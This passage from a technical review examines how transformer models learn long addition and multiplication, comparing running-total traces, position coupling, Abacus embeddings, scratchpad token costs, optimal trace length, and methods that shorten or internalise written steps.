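| Equal to the number of digits | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| Within 5 of the number of digits | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Learned by the model | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

The second column uses the correct answer to choose the best moment to stop, so it gives an upper limit on the network's accuracy in use. Even by that measure, the best version got fewer than half of the longer sums right. Looping did much better when the digits were already lined up. McLeish and colleagues' model with Abacus embeddings had an accuracy of 92.9% on sums longer than the training sums, up to 100 digits. Repeating layers and feeding the question back into every layer raised this to 99.1%.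 The two studies differ in number base, digit order and much else, but together they suggest that extra computation is of limited use to a model that cannot match digits by position.

### Running totals for many numbers

Lining up the columns is not enough when the model has to add more numbers than it saw in training. With ten numbers, a column total including the carry is at most 99, but with thirty it can reach 299, so a model trained on ten would need sums it has never done. It would also have to attend to thirty digits at once. A trace can avoid both problems by adding one number at a time.

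In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Cho, Cha and colleagues therefore combined a trace with position coupling. The trace lists the running totals, each written with the units digit first. For 57+48+96, the totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201, and the text is 057+048+096=000>750>501>102. Each token has two position numbers, one for its place value and one for which number in the list it belongs to.

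| Text | 057+ | 048+ | 096 | =000 | >750 | >501 | >102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place value | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
| Place in the list | 1 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 2 | 3 3 3 | 1 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 2 | 3 3 3 3 | 4 4 4 4 |

Units digits have place value 2, tens digits 3 and hundreds digits 4. To write the last total, the model adds the third number, 096, to the total with the same list number, 501, which is 105 backwards. Each step is an ordinary sum of two numbers, and the model uses the two position numbers to find the right digits.

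Cho and colleagues trained models with 63 million weights on 500,000 sums of 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. They then tested every combination of count and length up to 30 numbers of 30 digits, and counted an answer as right only if every token of the trace was also right. They repeated the experiment without the trace and with other position encodings.

| Position encoding | Without running totals | With running totals |
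|---|---|---|
| None | Only the trained sizes | Barely beyond them; failed at 13 numbers of 13 digits |
| FIRE | Only the trained sizes | Barely beyond them; failed at 13 numbers of 13 digits |
| Position coupling | Only the trained sizes | At least 67.8% for every size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits |

Together, the trace and the coupling tripled both the number of digits and the number of addends, though neither achieved much alone. A smaller network with two layers and two heads per layer did better, with a median accuracy of at least 90% at every problem size. To add 30 numbers of 30 digits, the model has to write 1,023 tokens without a mistake. If errors are independent, 90% accuracy means about one wrong token in 10,000.

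On sums of eleven numbers, a model without the trace attended to eleven earlier digits for each digit it wrote, while a model with the trace and the coupling attended to a small, fixed number, mainly one digit in the question and one in the previous total. Accuracy hardly changed when the training set ranged from 20,000 to 10 million sums, so the number of examples did not limit the other versions. Leaving out the zero-padding reduced accuracy somewhat, mostly for numbers of 25 digits or more.

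The same combination worked for parity, where the trace records whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Models using the trace alone worked up to about 35 bits, and those that also used coupled positions worked up to 100. For multiplication, the researchers needed a two-stage trace and three position numbers per token. After training on factors of up to 10 digits, the model multiplied 20-digit numbers by 15-digit ones with at least 78.55% accuracy. Without the trace, the model couldn't learn even products of the trained sizes with any of the position schemes.

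The case for lining up digits by position is strongest for adding two numbers with the answer written in reverse, because the answer already records everything the next step needs. When a calculation has intermediate results that do not appear in the answer, the model needs to write them down as well as find them.

### Position numbers made for the task

All these schemes depend on someone who knows how the task works to decide that digits of equal place value belong together, write a program that labels them, and choose a suitable text format. The rules assume one token per digit, so they do not apply directly to tokenisers that put up to three digits in a token. They also need changing for each new kind of sum. In 3.14+12.5, for example, the columns line up at the decimal point, so counting from either end of the numbers would pair the wrong digits. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they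 designed their traces and position numbers largely by intuition, and that they have no method for tasks whose structure is hidden or unknown.

Ordinary language models do not give digits of the same place value the same position number. Most open models use rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens and extends poorly to longer sums. Schemes that line up digits can be combined with it. Cho and colleagues trained a 12-layer model with coupled rotary positions on sums of up to 40 digits. It generalised much better, up to 100 digits, while the usual rotary encoding failed as soon as the sums exceeded 40. McLeish and colleagues also got better results when they combined Abacus embeddings with rotary encoding or FIRE. But they tested only arithmetic and sorting, not ordinary text, so the effect of these position numbers on a model's other abilities is unknown.

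Transformers can also fail on longer numbers even with a better layout. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication looks hard only because researchers write it as a line of text, and describes position coupling as a partial correction. On a two-dimensional grid, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights that repeatedly applies one local rule trained on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, then multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without error in tests. Transformers trained on the same grid learned each step perfectly, but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat it. Wei attributes this to attention, which spreads over the whole grid and so changes with its size.

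Index hints and running totals are text, so any language model can learn to write them without the network changes that position numbers require, but they make its answers longer.

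## What written steps cost, and training a model to leave them out

Each token in a trace lengthens the training text and the output the model must generate whenever it answers a sum. A comparison by number of examples leaves out both effects.

### Tokens instead of examples

Lee and colleagues calculated the total number of training tokens by multiplying the number of training examples by the average number of tokens in each. They counted every example in full, so 112+129=241 and 112+128=240 add up to 26 tokens, although they differ in only two characters.

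| Format | Tokens in the question | Tokens the model writes | Examples needed for 100% | Training text in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 5 | Not reached with 10,000 | 130,000 without reaching 100% |
| Reverse | 9 | 6 | More than 4,000 | More than 60,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 23 | 41 | 2,000 | 128,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 23 | 258 | 1,000 | 281,000 |

Among the three formats that reach 100% accuracy, those that need fewer examples need more tokens. The detailed scratchpad needs the fewest examples and the most tokens.

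It is less certain whether the reverse format or the simplified scratchpad needs fewer training tokens, because Lee and colleagues tried only a few training-set sizes. The simplified scratchpad may have needed anywhere from 1,000 to 2,000 examples, or 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the low end is close to the reverse format's figure. The detailed scratchpad needs the most tokens in either case, since even 500 examples, which were too few, contain 140,500 tokens.

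These totals count the training text once, but training repeats it many times. Over a whole training run, the scratchpad models processed only about two and a half times as many tokens as the reverse models.

The number of tokens a model writes in use has no such limit. To answer one sum, the reverse model writes 6 tokens and the detailed model writes 258, 43 times as many. Lee and colleagues tested each model on 10,000 sums, so the detailed model wrote about 2.6 million tokens in one test, nine times the length of its training text. Commercial services charge by the token, so long traces become expensive for anyone who uses the model often.

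Longer text also increases the computation needed for each token, because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. With standard attention, the computation for one pass grows with the square of the number of tokens, although Lee and colleagues describe it as cubic. Writing a whole answer does take cubic computation when the model recomputes everything for each new token, but most systems avoid this by storing earlier results.

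A detailed example is about 19 times as long as a reverse one. For NanoGPT, the ratio of computation is much closer to 19 than to the roughly 350 it would be if computation grew with the square of length. The model represents each token by 384 numbers, and at 281 tokens the comparisons between tokens make up about a tenth of its arithmetic. The rest grows in proportion to length. The comparisons would make up most of the arithmetic only beyond about 2,000 tokens, a length that the traces for 50-digit sums reach.

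Long traces make sense when examples are scarce and computation is plentiful. The amount of text varied greatly between formats when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, although examples seemed scarce because they used 1,000 sums in every format to stay within their budget. A reverse-format set as long as the detailed one would have had nearly 19,000 sums, if GPT-3's tokeniser gave the same ratio. They did not test whether that many would have closed the gap between Davinci's 80.9% with the reverse format and 99.5% with the detailed one.

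### The best length for a trace

A longer trace can also lower accuracy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, trained small transformers with five to nine layers to add lists of single digits, keeping only the last digit of the running total. The length of the trace depends on how many additions the model does per step. For 5+(4+((2+1)+3)), a model writes 3, 6, 0 and 5 if it does one addition per step, or just 6 and 5 if it does two.

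The training problems had 12 to 80 additions, with 1 to 12 in each step, and a marker after the question set the step size. Accuracy rose and then fell as the traces got longer. For problems with 24 additions, five steps worked best.

| Steps in the trace | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 68% |

The best number of steps grew with the number of additions and shrank as the model gained layers. Wu and colleagues explain this by two kinds of error. At each step the model has to copy the right numbers and then add them. Smaller steps make the adding much easier but hardly help with the copying. In training, the error on the answers to steps was about 10,000 times larger for the largest steps than for the smallest. The error on the copied numbers differed only by a factor of three and was larger for the small steps. Every extra step therefore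 adds another chance of a copying mistake. Models that fail on long sums make the same kind of mistake when they add the columns correctly but lose a digit.

Their model of the accuracy of a trace with N steps is

A(N) = α[(1 − σ)(1 − T/(NM))]^N

Here T is the number of additions, M is a measure of how many additions the network can handle in one step, σ is the chance of a copying error per step, and α is a constant. They assume σ is proportional to T, so σ = T/C for some constant C. The best number of steps, N, has an exact formula, which is roughly √(CT/2)/M when σ is small. A problem with four times as many additions needs about twice as many steps, each covering about twice as many additions. A network that can handle twice as many additions per step needs about half as many steps.

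*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts that the best traces are shorter for larger models, but objects that Wu and colleagues rely on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty. Their more general version requires only that the error on each step falls at a slowing rate as the steps get smaller, but it gives only a lower limit for the best number of steps. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) attributes the pattern to overfitting instead, arguing that larger models are more prone to it and that long traces make it worse. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a best amount of reasoning text across ten tasks and many language models.

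Wu and colleagues found the pattern in ordinary language models too. On hard competition mathematics, the best solutions had about 14 steps for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and about 4 for one with 72 billion. That test used only 30 questions per model, and a model's solution may be long because the problem is hard for it. The experiment with lists of digits is better evidence because the researchers set the length themselves.

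Column addition differs from their task, which has no carries and a single running digit. Still, the GPT-3 results suggest the same conclusion, since only Davinci, the largest model, learned well from the simplified scratchpad. The tokeniser could also explain why the smaller models did worse.

If the best length depends on the model, one trace format cannot suit models of every size. Wu and colleagues trained a six-layer model only on traces of its best length, and it beat a nine-layer model trained on traces of mixed lengths. Training this way requires knowing the best length in advance. They found it by testing many lengths, and it is hard to estimate for less regular problems.

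### Shortening the trace after learning it

A model can also learn from full traces first and shorten them later. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, tried this on three tasks, including addition, with Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion). For addition, they started from 2,885 sums of numbers with up to three digits, each with one written step per column.

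1. Train the model on full traces, with an instruction that gives the number of steps, such as "Solve it in 3 steps".
2. Ask it to solve the same sums in one or two fewer steps.
3. Keep the answers that are correct and have fewer steps.
4. Train a new model on the full traces together with the shorter ones, and repeat from the second stage.

After each round they also trained a model on the same mixture without the instruction, so it chose the number of steps itself. The loop resembles the self-improvement method for longer sums, except that here the correct answers are known, so the filter can check the model's answers against them.

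The second stage failed at first for Llama 2, which wrote every step even when asked for fewer. Liu and colleagues therefore added examples in which a program had merged two neighbouring columns into one two-digit step. With these, the model always used the requested number of steps. It got 98% of its answers right with one step fewer and 83% with two fewer.

The table gives the accuracy after five rounds, with the average number of written steps in brackets. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

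| Model and training | Both numbers up to 3 digits | One number of 4 to 7 digits | Both numbers of 4 to 7 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, full traces only | 100% (2.9) | 0.1% (3.3) | 0% (3.7) |
| Llama 2, five rounds | 99.2% (1.5) | 14.0% (1.5) | 4.8% (2.1) |
| Phi-3-mini, full traces only | 99.9% (2.9) | 35.9% (5.0) | 5.4% (5.4) |
| Phi-3-mini, five rounds with merged examples | 99.9% (2.1) | 46.6% (2.3) | 15.0% (2.6) |
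| Phi-3-mini, five rounds without merged examples | 99.8% (2.5) | 55.5% (4.5) | 25.1% (5.3) |

Liu and colleagues found that, at the trained lengths, Llama 2 halved the number of steps it wrote and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The text probably shrank by less than half, because a step that adds several digits is longer than one that adds a single digit.

Accuracy on longer sums rose, but most answers were still wrong. A complete trace for two numbers of four to seven digits has about six steps on average. Llama 2 wrote only 3.7 steps after training on full traces, so it must have left out columns. After five rounds it wrote about two steps and added roughly three digits in each, which kept the number of steps within the range it had seen in training. That may explain part of its gain, but it can't explain the best result, which came from the Phi-3-mini model trained without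 merged examples. That model still wrote more than five steps on the hardest sums.

Extra training does not explain the gain either. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on full traces for about as many training steps as the mixed data required, and it got none of the longer sums right. Some of the differences are within the variation between runs, though. Phi-3-mini's rise from 35.9% to 46.6% is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure, about 12 points, but its rise from 5.4% to 25.1% on the hardest sums is much larger than the variation.

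The full traces remained useful as training data. In the algebra task, Phi-3-mini models trained only on the shortened solutions solved 7.9% of the hardest problems, compared with 11.1% for models trained on both full and shortened solutions. Liu and colleagues had no rule for how many rounds to run, and the last round was not always the best.

### Removing every step

Nye and colleagues found no significant benefit from training with the trace and then removing all of it at once. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed the trace a few tokens at a time, a method they call stepwise internalisation. For arithmetic, they tested multiplication but not addition.

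Deng and colleagues write every number units first, so 12×34 becomes 2 1 × 4 3. The trace is 8 4 + 0 6 3, which stands for the partial products 48 and 360, and the answer, 408, is written 8 0 4. Once the model has learned the full trace, the training program deletes the 8 from the start and trains the model further, then deletes the 4, and so on until only the question and answer remain. Each deletion abruptly changes what the model has to predict, which made training unstable. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights, at each deletion. They also occasionally removed a few more tokens than the schedule required, to give the model some practice with the next stage.

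GPT-2 small trained this way multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time without writing any steps, and it answered eleven times as fast as a model that wrote them. When GPT-2 small was trained directly on questions and answers, it got 29% of the problems right with four-digit numbers and none with seven-digit numbers.

Leaving out the steps saves computation when the model is used, but it requires much more training. Deng and colleagues used 808,000 multiplication problems of each size. The trace for two seven-digit numbers has 148 tokens, and they removed eight of them in each pass through the data, which takes about 19 passes, or 15 million examples. Removing the tokens twice as fast gave worse results. For 11-digit numbers, the model still needed part of the trace, but with that part it got over 70% of the answers right and ran four times as fast as a model that wrote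 the full trace.

The directly trained model had as many examples, so the experiment shows that steps can make a hard calculation learnable, but it does not measure how many examples they save. The method has less room to help with addition in the reverse format, because the answer digits already reveal the carries, whereas the answer to a multiplication does not contain the partial products. It might help more with plain addition.

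After this training, Mistral 7B solved 51% of the school word problems in GSM8K without writing steps, compared with 38% after ordinary direct training and 68% when it wrote the steps. *SIM-CoT* (2025) lists several later methods that also move the intermediate work into the network's internal states, and its own method adds a training signal for each hidden step.

### Models that add directly

A pretrained model can sometimes learn to add long numbers without training on written steps. Liu and Low (2023), in *Goat*, fine-tuned a version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights on arithmetic problems from a generator program. It added and subtracted large numbers almost perfectly without writing steps. Liu and Low classed multi-digit multiplication and division as unlearnable without steps, so they used steps only for these operations, breaking each problem into a series of smaller tasks that the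 model could learn.

Liu and Low credit the result to LLaMA's tokeniser, which splits numbers consistently, and call the same result almost impossible for earlier models such as Bloom and OPT. Consistent splitting can't be the only requirement, because Davinci did poorly on plain sums even when the digits were spaced apart.

Quirke and Barez (2024) examined how a one-layer transformer trained on addition does the calculation internally. It works on the answer digits in parallel and does badly on rare sums with long carry chains. The larger networks in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* can handle these chains.

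Testing on random sums is a poor way to find this weakness. Shintani built a simple baseline that looks up each column in a table of the cases that occur in the training sums. It got every answer right when the test set was a random fifth of all two-digit sums, but every answer wrong when the test set consisted of sums with long carry chains and the training set had none.

Shintani also measured attention in the small networks that had learned to use the hundreds digit only as a carry marker. While the networks made this mistake, about two thirds of their attention went to the lower digits. After training on examples that targeted the mistake, that share fell to 35–44%.

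The best evidence on long addition by the large models of 2026 is Mohsenvand's comparison, in which the leading models made mistakes only at 300 digits or more. But those scores do not measure addition without written steps. Only the small Qwen model had a separate score for direct answers, and it solved about a tenth of the problems that way.
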